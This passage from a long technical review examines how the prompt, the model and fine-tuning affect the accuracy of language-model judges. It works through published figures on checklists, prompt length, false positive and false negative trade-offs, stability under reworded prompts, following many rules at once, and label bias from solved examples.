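In one of their illustrations, a user asks for the date of the 15th day after Christmas 2024, with step-by-step reasoning, in JSON (a structured data format). Reply A gives January 9, 2025 in JSON. Reply B gives the same date in plain text. Reply C is in JSON but gives December 30, 2024. The three questions below are theirs, but the scores are invented.

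| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply give a detailed analysis? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Is it correctly formatted as JSON? | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Does it include the answer "Jan 9 2025"? | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The judge doesn't have to count days, because the third question contains the answer. But C, which has the wrong date, gets a higher average than B, which has the right one. With a pass mark of 0.55, C would be a false positive. Wei and colleagues address this in a second version, which learns a weight for each question from human scores.

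A stricter remedy is to pass a reply only if the judge answers "yes" to every question, which lowers false positives but rejects more good replies. Suppose the list has six questions and the judge gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. A reply with one fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and answers the other five questions correctly, which happens in 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or about 4 percent of cases. But the judge also rejects 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent, of the replies that have no fault.

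Wei and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Random guessing would agree 33 percent of the time, and people agree with each other about 65 percent of the time. The last column uses the simple average.

| Judge | Own analysis, then a score | Six fixed questions | Questions for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
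| Gemma-2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.8% | 35.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |

These are large gains for models of this size. Llama-3.2 1B hardly changed, but Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is half as big, rose from 24.9 to 54.3 percent, so size alone doesn't decide which judges benefit. Using yes-or-no questions isn't enough to produce these gains. The six fixed questions in the middle column, which covered general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, helped the very weak judges somewhat but made the two strongest in the table worse.

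Fixed questions can work when they fit the task closely. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions written for one kind of text, such as summaries, with about 25 for each quality being judged. The score is the share of "yes" answers. On summaries, Llama-3.1 8B's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.24 with G-Eval, a common method that asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and 0.41 with the checklist. The gain was smaller for Gemma-2 9B (0.38 to 0.43) and almost nil for Qwen2.5 7B (0.41 to 0.42).

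The three small judges also continued to disagree with each other. With the checklist, their alpha rose from 0.06 to 0.24, still far below the large judges' 0.67. A small model may therefore interpret even a precise question differently from another model.

Lee and colleagues asked related questions together in one prompt, after a pilot found no noticeable difference from asking them separately. This conflicts with the RocketEval finding that earlier answers influence later ones. Asking separately is probably safer for a very small judge, since Wei and colleagues saw the most interference at that size. The extra calls needn't add much computation, because they all begin with the same text and a server can store and reuse its processing of that part.

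Later work has continued to use separate questions. *Ask, Don’t Judge* describes a system that breaks criteria into the smallest possible yes-or-no questions and has a model answer each one independently. *AutoChecklist* (2026) adapts published checklist methods into one software library, and warns against letting the scores replace human judgment in high-stakes settings without careful validation. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) presents the most direct challenge, finding that checklists do not always improve evaluation. Even the questions that made evaluation worse often resembled ones that people had written, so a checklist needs testing even if it looks sensible.

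### Training the standard into the model

The other way to keep the prompt short is to fine-tune the judge, which means training it further on cases that people have marked. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 because Vicuna-13B was nearly useless as a judge without it. Depending on the prompt, between 22.5 and 78.8 percent of its replies broke the required format. They trained it on 20,000 human votes and had it choose among three fixed outcomes, so it no longer needed to follow a format.

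Wang and Lee needed far less data. They collected 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, had seven small models answer each one, and asked experts to score the answers from −2 to 2 on six qualities. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B to produce the experts' scores. Its alpha was 0.577. The best commercial model they tried, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.246 with a zero-shot prompt. (The abstract gives the lead as 0.23, but the results table puts it at 0.33.)

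Their rubric suggests why scored examples might work better than rules here. An answer scores 0 for completeness if it is "mostly complete but lacking a few supporting details" and 1 if it has "minimal omissions". Nobody could tell exactly where 0 ends and 1 begins from that wording alone, but the experts' scores show where they drew the line in practice.

The figure of 0.577 is probably too high. Wang and Lee added altered copies to their data, for example by rewording the instructions or reordering the parts, before splitting it into training and test sets, so copies of the same answer could end up in both. Training without the altered copies gave 0.430 to 0.438, a safer estimate that is still well above the commercial models' scores.

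Training on a broad mix of judging tasks may help less than training on the specific task. Prometheus 2, a 7B model fine-tuned as a general judge, matched human judgments in 55.7 percent of cases on the test that Wei and colleagues used. Qwen2.5 1.5B, given a checklist but no training as a judge, reached 60.7 percent.

### Whether the gains belong to the small judge

A defender of short prompts can object that the small judge doesn't do the difficult part in many of these results. GPT-4o wrote RocketEval's questions, some of which contain the solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers for the Qwen 3 judges. Fine-tuning changes the model, so results from fine-tuned judges don't show that a small model can use a detailed prompt. Before Wang and Lee settled on their training method, their Qwen3 1.7B could not produce scores in the required form.

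The objection is largely right for RocketEval. Writing the questions for a set of queries costs about as much as having GPT-4o judge one model's replies to those queries. The method saves money when a developer reuses the questions. Judging 1,000 models or versions on 1,024 queries would cost about $3,400 with GPT-4o and $71 with Llama-3 8B, including the questions. In a hospital that checks each extracted diagnosis once, every case would need new questions, so the larger model might as well judge the case itself. The hospital would also have to send its texts to an outside service, which a local judge was supposed to avoid.

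The objection does not hold for the safety rubric, which improved the 1.7B and 4B judges by 11 to 13 points with no change to the models and no solution in the prompt. It is also weak against CheckEval. GPT-4o expanded that checklist, but people wrote the original questions, and without the expansion the average correlation on summaries fell only from 0.48 to 0.46. Both sets of guidance were written once and then used for every case of the same kind.

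The two sides disagree less about fine-tuning than they seem to. A fine-tuned judge can work with a short prompt, but only because people first taught it their standard with hundreds of marked answers. It is also harder to correct than a prompted one. If the hotel decides that room numbers no longer matter, someone can delete rule 4 from a prompt in a minute, while a fine-tuned judge must be trained again on newly marked answers.

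## The case that the model matters more and prompts trade one error for another

A third view is that the model largely determines how many mistakes a judge makes, while the prompt mostly determines which kind. The arguments for short and long prompts both assume instead that the prompt matters most. If the third view is right, a longer prompt reduces false positives by making the judge reject more answers in general, including correct ones. Accuracy would barely change, so anyone who checked only accuracy would miss the effect.

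The main evidence is Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of ten reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Each judge saw the question, the verified answer and Gemini's answer, and replied "true" or "false". The test compared three prompts. The minimal prompt does little more than ask for the verdict, the short one adds fuller instructions and four solved cases, and the long one has principles, steps and fourteen solved cases. Every model ran at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12,000 verdicts per prompt, and the effort level made almost no difference.

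The paper reports errors and leniency shares. Multiplying them gives the counts in the last two columns.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Leniency share | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

With the long prompt instead of the minimal one, the judges accepted 81 fewer wrong answers and rejected 150 more correct ones. About 300 verdicts changed from "true" to "false" and about 70 changed the other way, yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

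Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful each error is. The long prompt beats the minimal one only if a false positive does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a false negative, which may well be true of a wrong diagnosis in a database. But the short prompt gives 47 fewer false positives than the minimal one and adds only 27 false negatives. Going from short to long avoids another 34 false positives but loses 123 correct answers, so a false positive would have to be 3.6 times as harmful as a false negative to justify the extra length.

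### The same prompt, ten different effects

The totals hide large differences between models. Each model gave 1,200 verdicts with each prompt.

| Judge | False positives, minimal → long | False negatives, minimal → long |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 43 → 36 | 5 → 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 → 30 | 12 → 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 → 21 | 6 → 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 → 18 | 16 → 26 |
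| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 → 17 | 6 → 21 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 |

With the long prompt, only Haiku, GPT-5.5, Qwen and gpt-oss clearly traded one error for the other. Gemini, GLM, Sonnet and Kimi accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each rejected about 50 more correct answers without accepting fewer wrong ones. Those two models account for 97 of the 150 extra false negatives. For the other eight together, the long prompt reduced total errors from 352 to 321.

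Long prompts make judges stricter on average, but that average is a poor guide to how any one model will behave. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the 1,200 verdicts come from judging the same 600 answers twice.

The choice of model affected false positives more than the choice of prompt did. Over all three prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wrong answer about 208 times and gpt-oss 120b about 32 times. Both models judged the same 600 answers, so Gemini's false positive rate must be about 6.5 times as high. The paper doesn't state how many of those answers were wrong, so the rates themselves can't be calculated. With the minimal prompt, gpt-oss accepted fewer wrong answers than any of the other nine models did with the long one, though the closest model accepted only slightly more.

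That comparison uses the extremes, which are likely to be further apart among ten models than among three prompts. A fairer comparison is the average difference between two judges that differ only in model or only in prompt. Two models with the same prompt differed by about 17 false positives on average, and two prompts with the same model by about 7. Much of that gap comes from Gemini 3.7 Flash, a very lenient judge. Without it, the averages are about 10 and 7, so the model still matters more.

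Gemini 3.7 Flash may also be a special case. It was judging answers by another Gemini model, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favored them. It might be less of an outlier on answers from a different company's model.

### A stricter judge or a worse one

A judge may reject more correct answers either because its certainty threshold for accepting any answer has risen or because it has become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

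Suppose a judge sorts 100 correct and 100 wrong answers by how well each seems to match the reference. The numbers are invented.

| Apparent match | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 | 15 |
| Probable | 15 | 15 |
| Doubtful | 7 | 25 |
| None | 3 | 45 |

With a lax prompt, the judge accepts both clear and probable matches, a total of 90 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. With a stricter prompt, it accepts only clear matches, a total of 75 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. The judge sorts answers exactly as well as before and makes 40 errors either way, but its leniency share falls from 75 to 38 percent.

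Now suppose the longer prompt confuses the judge, so that 15 of the correct answers no longer look like probable matches, while its assessment of the wrong answers doesn't change. With the lax threshold, it accepts 75 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. It now makes 55 errors and rejects no more wrong answers than before, yet the leniency share falls here too, to 55 percent.

The leniency share therefore can't distinguish a stricter judge from a worse one. A better measure is the gap between the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted:

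gap = true positive rate − false positive rate

The gap is 60 points for the original judge (90 − 30), 60 for the stricter one (75 − 15), and 45 for the confused one (75 − 30). With real judges, the gap usually changes a little when the threshold moves, so a small change is not evidence that the judge's ability has changed.

For some of the ten models, the direction of the change is clear without knowing how many answers were wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected far more correct answers with the long prompt and accepted no fewer wrong ones, so their gap must have narrowed. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 improved slightly. gpt-oss 120b avoided 12 false positives but added 16 false negatives, so its gap widened only if fewer than 43 percent of the answers were wrong.

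The long prompt also changed the question, which could explain the narrower gap. Without that change, a narrower gap would normally mean that the long prompt had made Terra and DeepSeek worse judges.

### Who decided what was correct

The long prompt instructs the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response over one critical error. Suppose Gemini reaches the right number by a faulty argument. A judge that followed the minimal prompt would probably accept the response, while one that followed the long prompt would reject it.

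This problem is worse because the judges' own votes settled all but 47 of the 600 answers. All 60 judge designs (ten models, each with three prompts and two levels of effort) agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90 percent of them agreed on another 124. Every recorded error is therefore on one of those 124 answers or one of the 47 that Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled by hand.

Splitting the errors by how the truth was settled changes the picture:

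| | False positives, minimal → long | False negatives, minimal → long |
|---|---|---|
| 124 answers settled by majority | 33 → 20 | 14 → 139 |
| 47 answers settled by hand | 297 → 229 | 62 → 87 |

On the answers settled by hand, the long prompt raised the judges' accuracy from 61.8 to 66.3 percent. Of the 150 extra false negatives, 125 were on answers settled by majority vote, and only a third of the designs in that majority used the long prompt. If a few long-prompt judges rejected an answer with the correct number because its proof was bad, they were outvoted and the study counted their verdicts as errors.

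This applies especially to Terra and DeepSeek. About 40 of each model's extra false negatives were on answers settled by majority. The two models may have become worse judges, or they may have followed the instruction about reasoning more strictly than the other models did. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a person would have to read the rejected responses to find out.

The results may also not apply to small judges. Qwen 3.8 27B has roughly twice as many parameters as the largest small model, and none of the other nine judges is known to be small. All ten followed the long prompt well enough to stay above 93 percent accuracy. A weak judge might stop following the rules altogether. Thakur and colleagues' prompt-length test suggests this, since weaker judges' agreement fell as prompts got longer.

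### Where detail helped

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found a task on which longer prompts made the same ten models agree more closely with people. The models used four numerical scales to rate how toxic 521 sentences were, and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Agreement with the human ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.910 with the minimal prompt, 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one. The average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on the seven-point scale.

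The same three levels of detail made almost no difference when the judges rated whether sentences were positive or negative, with alpha staying between 0.963 and 0.964. People agree much less about toxicity than about sentiment, so the judges probably had more to gain on toxicity from the long prompt, which explained the points on the scale and gave examples with known human scores. This fits the earlier finding that a safety rubric helped small Qwen 3 judges more than thinking did.

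But part of the gain came from clearing up a confusing scale. On the scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Detailed prompts corrected much of this. Across all four scales, the average bias (how far a judge's mean rating was from people's) fell from 0.21 points with the minimal prompt to 0.12 with the long one. Without the −3 to 3 scale, it fell only from 0.14 to 0.11.

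No model was best throughout, which also complicates the advice to choose the model first. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but came ninth out of ten in two others. Someone who tests models with only one prompt can therefore pick a model that would do badly with another. Averaging the ratings of three models helped more reliably. With the same prompt and scale, it reduced bias by 28 percent for sentiment and 19 percent for toxicity, more than averaging one model's ratings over the three prompts did.

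### False positive rates of smaller judges

For smaller judges, the best available figures are from Thakur and colleagues' trivia experiment of 2024. The paper does not list false positive rates, but its leniency model makes it possible to estimate them. In that model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, and P_+ is the probability that a guess comes out as "correct". The judge can accept a wrong answer only by guessing, so

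false positive rate = (1 − P_c) × P_+

false negative rate = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

The two rates add up to 1 − P_c, so P_c equals the gap in the invented example and measures how well the judge separates correct from wrong answers. P_+ describes whether the judge's errors tend to be false positives or false negatives.

The estimates come from rounded figures and a simple model, so the last column gives, as a check, the smallest share of wrong answers each judge could have accepted. People accepted 69.75 percent of the answers on average. If a judge accepted more than that, at least the excess must have come from the 30.25 percent that people rejected. Mistral 7B, for example, accepted 79.8 percent, so it must have accepted at least 33 percent of the wrong answers.

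| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated false negative rate | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
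| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

JudgeLM 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, cannot have the estimated false positive rate of 0.06 that makes it look like the strictest judge by far. The answers it accepted imply a rate of at least 0.16. The printed P_+ of 0.19 may instead be the probability of guessing "incorrect". If so, the false positive rate would be 0.26, and JudgeLM would have accepted about 73 percent of all answers, close to the actual 74.5 percent.

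The formula's estimate for Mistral 7B is also too low, and its estimates for two other small judges are further off. It gives 0.28 for Llama-2 7B, whose scores imply at least 0.50, and 0.27 for Llama-3 8B, whose scores imply at least 0.44. The estimates for the remaining judges in the table are consistent with their scores.

Even with these corrections, the differences between models are large. The judges all marked the same answers, apparently with the same 58-token prompt, but the share of wrong answers they accepted ranged from about a tenth to a half. Apart from the doubtful JudgeLM figure, the estimated false negative rates in the table are all 0.04 or less. So with a short prompt, the weaker judges of 2024 differed from the strong ones mainly in how many wrong answers they accepted.

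Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B have the same P_+, 0.82, so their errors lean equally toward acceptance. But the smaller model's false positive rate is nearly twice as high because it makes more errors. A judge's false positive rate therefore depends on how many errors it makes as well as their direction. A prompt that only made the smaller model stricter would lower that rate but cause it to reject more correct answers, and would not give it the larger model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

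Size alone does not explain the table either. Llama-3.1 8B accepted fewer wrong answers than the older Llama-2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. Llama-2 70B also accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", whatever the question was.

The leniency model's main weakness is the assumption that a judge guesses blindly when it fails to apply the rules. Real judges fail much more often on some kinds of answers than on others. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, rejected 98 percent of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34 percent of those that gave just part of the required answer. The rates in the table therefore depend on the mix of wrong answers in this quiz.

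### A small judge that was too strict

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) found that a newer small judge was strict, although the 2024 results could suggest that small judges are always lenient. They needed a judge to decide whether an answer meant the same as a reference, for example whether "Poland" matches "The early Polish state". In a preliminary test, they compared Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters.

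The difference in accuracy averaged only 1.4 percentage points. When the two judges disagreed, the smaller one was usually stricter. In particular, it rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so its typical mistake was a false negative.

This was a brief check to justify using the cheaper judge, and Saparina and Lapata do not report how many errors of each kind either model made. It still gives a reason to be careful with a common remedy. Someone who has read that small judges are lenient might add "if in doubt, answer no" to the prompt. That could help Mistral 7B, which accepted at least a third of the wrong answers in the trivia test, but it would probably make Qwen3 4B reject even more of the correct answers.

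### When only the wording changes

A long prompt differs from a short one in its wording as well as its length and content. If wording alone changes many verdicts, comparing one short prompt with one long prompt can be misleading. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of wording with 25 judges and 880 items. One pair of prompts was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a yes or no answer.

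A judge may also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore gave each judge the same prompt twice as well as a reworded one, and subtracted:

cost of rewording = agreement on the repeated prompt − agreement on the reworded prompt

(They write the difference the other way round, so their figures are negative.)

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the judges checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two replies, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. When they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, agreement fell by 18.1 points. Much of that drop was due to the five-point scale, since the drop was only 7.4 points when the ratings were reduced to "high" and "low".

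A judge can change its verdict on twenty answers, ten in each direction, and keep the same number of false positives, so these changes are not a measure of lost accuracy. But they do mean that a difference of a few points between one short prompt and one long one could come from the choice of words rather than the length. Testing two or three wordings of each would show the effect of length much more clearly.

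Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size did not predict stability within the Qwen3 family. Their figures for checking facts show what this means in practice:

| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when the prompt is repeated | 91.2% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Same verdict when the prompt is reworded | 85.2% | 88.8% | 95.2% |
| Cost of rewording (points) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

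Rewording the prompt added a similar amount of disagreement at all three sizes. The smallest judge gave a different verdict in about 15 percent of cases after rewording, and the largest in about 5 percent. But most of that difference arose because the smallest judge's verdicts varied more even when the prompt stayed the same, although the researchers had set the randomness of its output to zero. On all four tasks, agreement between repeated runs and agreement between rewordings both rose with size. The smaller Qwen3 judges were therefore less stable, but not clearly more sensitive to wording.

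Unreadable outputs probably explain part of this on some tasks. When Qwen3 8B chose between two replies, 11 percent of its outputs contained no usable verdict, compared with none for Qwen3 32B. For checking facts, the figure was under 1 percent at every model size.

Another small judge, Llama-3 8B, had almost the reverse problem. It gave the same verdict 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 88.4 percent when the prompt was reworded. A reliability test that only repeated the same prompt would have missed this sensitivity to wording.

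An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, based on three judges from one company, concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues dropped that claim after testing 25 judges, because the harm from rewording prompts varied about as much between judges on one task as between tasks for one judge. The new version still includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired prompts call for exactly the same judgment.

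*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge chose the better of two good replies to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. Removing the randomness setting lowered this to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

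For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt, running each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict changed on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Chance probably explains at most one of these five changes, judging by how often 20 runs gave the same majority as 50. But the second prompt added step-by-step instructions rather than just rewording the first. The replies were also close in quality, which makes changes more likely than when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

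In this small test, the prompt mattered about as much as the model. Changing the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of cases, and the two models disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions (24 percent). OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison can't show whether a smaller judge would be less stable.

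## What in a long prompt does the harm

In Thakur and colleagues' tests, weaker judges agreed less with people when the prompt grew from 58 to 301 tokens. But the longer prompt also had more rules and a more confusing answer format. Other long prompts add solved examples or ask the judge to reason before it answers. Any of these could cause errors, and each needs a different remedy. For example, cutting a prompt in half won't help much if the errors occur because four of its five solved examples end in "yes".

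### Length itself

For each token that a language model writes, it divides its attention among the tokens it has read. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the share that goes to the relevant text as

share = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^sⱼ)

where s is the attention score of the relevant text and each sⱼ is the score of some other token. Because the scores are exponents, resemblance can matter more than quantity. Suppose e^s is 100. A thousand neutral tokens worth 0.01 each add only 10 to the denominator, so the relevant text keeps 91 percent. Two near-copies worth 80 each add 160 and leave it with 38 percent.

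In an early padding test in 2024, Levy and colleagues hid two key facts in a long text and asked a question that required both. Models did worse when there was too much irrelevant text, according to the summary in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025).

A long prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can still find the facts it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by having models recite each problem. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Du and colleagues then hid the padding from the model's attention, so that only a gap in position remained. With the smallest gap they tried, 3,750 tokens, Llama lost 11.3 points on the exam questions and Mistral 7B lost 4.7.

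Liu disputes that this measures length, because such gaps never occur in training. When Qwen2.5 1.5B had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens, hiding the padding lowered its accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same padding visible did not lower it. Of the five models Liu tested, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, four stayed at 97 percent or above with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral text. The fifth, OLMo-2 1B, fell to 91 percent at 2,048 tokens.

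Finding a code is easier than judging, so the exam questions are a better guide. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1 percent on them without padding, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 percent with the same amount of whitespace. Even filler that contains no information can therefore lower scores if it is odd enough.

Most of these lengths are far beyond that of an ordinary judge prompt. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) comes closer, with a test that padded each item in a batch from about 136 to 326 tokens using sentences such as "The sky is blue". Success rates stayed broadly similar, so length alone is unlikely to explain a drop between 58 and 301 tokens. It could matter for a prompt with several thousand tokens of examples.

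### The number of rules

If a model follows each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it follows every rule in a ten-rule prompt in about 60 percent of cases (0.95¹⁰). With 80 rules, the figure is 1.7 percent.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured this with writing tasks that had one to ten compatible rules, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. A program checked every rule. The last two columns below show the average success rates raised to the tenth power, which is how often a model would follow all ten rules if its success on each were independent.

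| Model | A rule on its own | Each rule among ten | All ten rules | Predicted from rules alone | Predicted from rules among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 82% | 72% | 2% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 91% | 74% | 4% | 39% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |

Models, especially small ones, had more trouble following each rule when it was given with others. Multiplying the success rates for each rule gives a good prediction of how often a model follows all of them, as long as those rates are measured with the rules given together. Harada and colleagues did this calculation for six models. Their predictions for ten rules were off by 34 points on average when they used rates from rules tested alone, and by 2 points when they used rates from rules tested together.

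Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, explains that rules that apply to the same text aren't independent, because every new rule narrows the set of texts that can satisfy the others. In the coding half of Harada and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under 80 characters 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2 percent of the time when there were five others.

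Failures can also come in groups. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), one wrong sentence count breaks every rule that depends on it. But the average correlation between failures was only 0.067 across 15 mostly large models, so this barely changes the arithmetic.

Some tests use far more than ten rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to work up to 500 given words into a business report, and the best managed 68 percent of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 rerun of the test, puts the improvement in newer models at about tenfold. Even so, Eliav (2026) found in *Prompt Design at Scale* that none of five current models produced a single answer free of violations when given 80 rules, far more than most judge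 prompts have. This was true whether the rules were written as a list, a table or plain prose.

A judge also has an easier job than a writer, because a writer has to follow all ten rules in every text, while a judge needs only the ones relevant to the case. If a fault note's only defect is a missing room number, the judge can correctly reject it using that rule alone. When an output must satisfy every rule, overlooking the one it breaks leads to a false positive, and misapplying one it satisfies leads to a false negative. More rules could therefore increase either kind of error.

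Harada and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether answers followed all their rules. With five rules, 57.4 percent of the answers did and GPT-4o accepted 81.5 percent. With ten rules, 21.3 percent did and it accepted 65.7 percent. The gap between the two figures grew from 24 to 44 points, but this doesn't show that extra rules made the judge more lenient, because there were also nearly twice as many wrong answers to accept. In both cases, GPT-4o must have accepted at least 56 percent of the wrong answers (24.1 / 42.6 and 44.4 / 78.7). These are minimums, so the true rates could still differ.

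Asking about each rule separately doesn't always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on two judges that checked student chemistry answers against either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Over 819 verdicts, one judge was 0.9 points less accurate with the whole rubric and the other was 0.7 points more accurate, both within the margin of error. Neither judge is known to be a small model, so Wei and colleagues' 1.5B judge, whose answers did influence each other, may be a better guide to what small judges need.

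### Examples that favor one label

Solved cases can bias a judge through their labels alone. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that GPT-3 favored labels that were frequent in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training text. The last bias can lead a judge to favor one verdict word over another even when the prompt has no examples.

The paper's remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean and divides it out. The user keeps the prompt, replaces the case with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. If p is the list of label probabilities for a real case and p_cf the list for the content-free input, the corrected scores are

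q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

The matrix W divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax turns these ratios into probabilities without changing their order, so the verdict is the label with the largest ratio.

Suppose a judge without examples assigns "True" a probability of 0.40 for a wrong answer, and so rejects it. The prompt is then extended with five solved cases, of which four, including the last, are labeled "True". With "N/A" in place of the case to be judged, the judge now assigns "True" a probability of 0.70. If the examples multiply the odds of "True" on the real case by 0.70 / 0.30, its probability rises to 0.61 and the judge accepts the wrong answer.

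| | True | False | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case, no examples | 0.40 | 0.60 | reject |
| Real case, unbalanced examples | 0.61 | 0.39 | accept |
| "N/A", unbalanced examples | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Second row divided by third | 0.87 | 1.30 | reject |

With two labels, this is only a shift of threshold: the bar for "True" rises from 50 to 70 percent.

For a judge that compares two texts, however, "N/A" isn't neutral. It doesn't match "tap dripping, room 12", so a sound judge should answer "False". If the judge gives "True" a probability of only 0.10, calibration lowers the threshold for "True" to 0.10, and the judge accepts many more wrong answers. Putting "N/A" in both places causes the opposite problem, because identical texts match.

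The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) covers two later methods. Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, which wouldn't match a reference either. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of real cases, because both earlier methods can misjudge it when the input has more than one sentence. That avoids the "N/A" problem, but if 90 percent of the outputs are correct, an accurate judge should mostly answer "True", and the correction could treat this as bias. Balancing the labels and varying their order is simpler and probably safer.

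Label bias does not explain the clearest case of examples harming a weaker judge. In the SQL test of 2023, adding five examples to the prompt led GPT-3.5 to accept many more non-equivalent pairs when it reasoned step by step. A bias toward "equivalent" should also have made it accept more equivalent pairs, but that rate hardly changed. GPT-3.5 then accepted both kinds about equally often, so it could no longer tell them apart.

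### Examples and rules that mislead

A judge might also copy the verdict from the example that looks most like the new case. If "window will not close" and "window will not open" are different faults in one example, a weak judge may answer "no" to the next pair about windows, whatever faults the pair describes.

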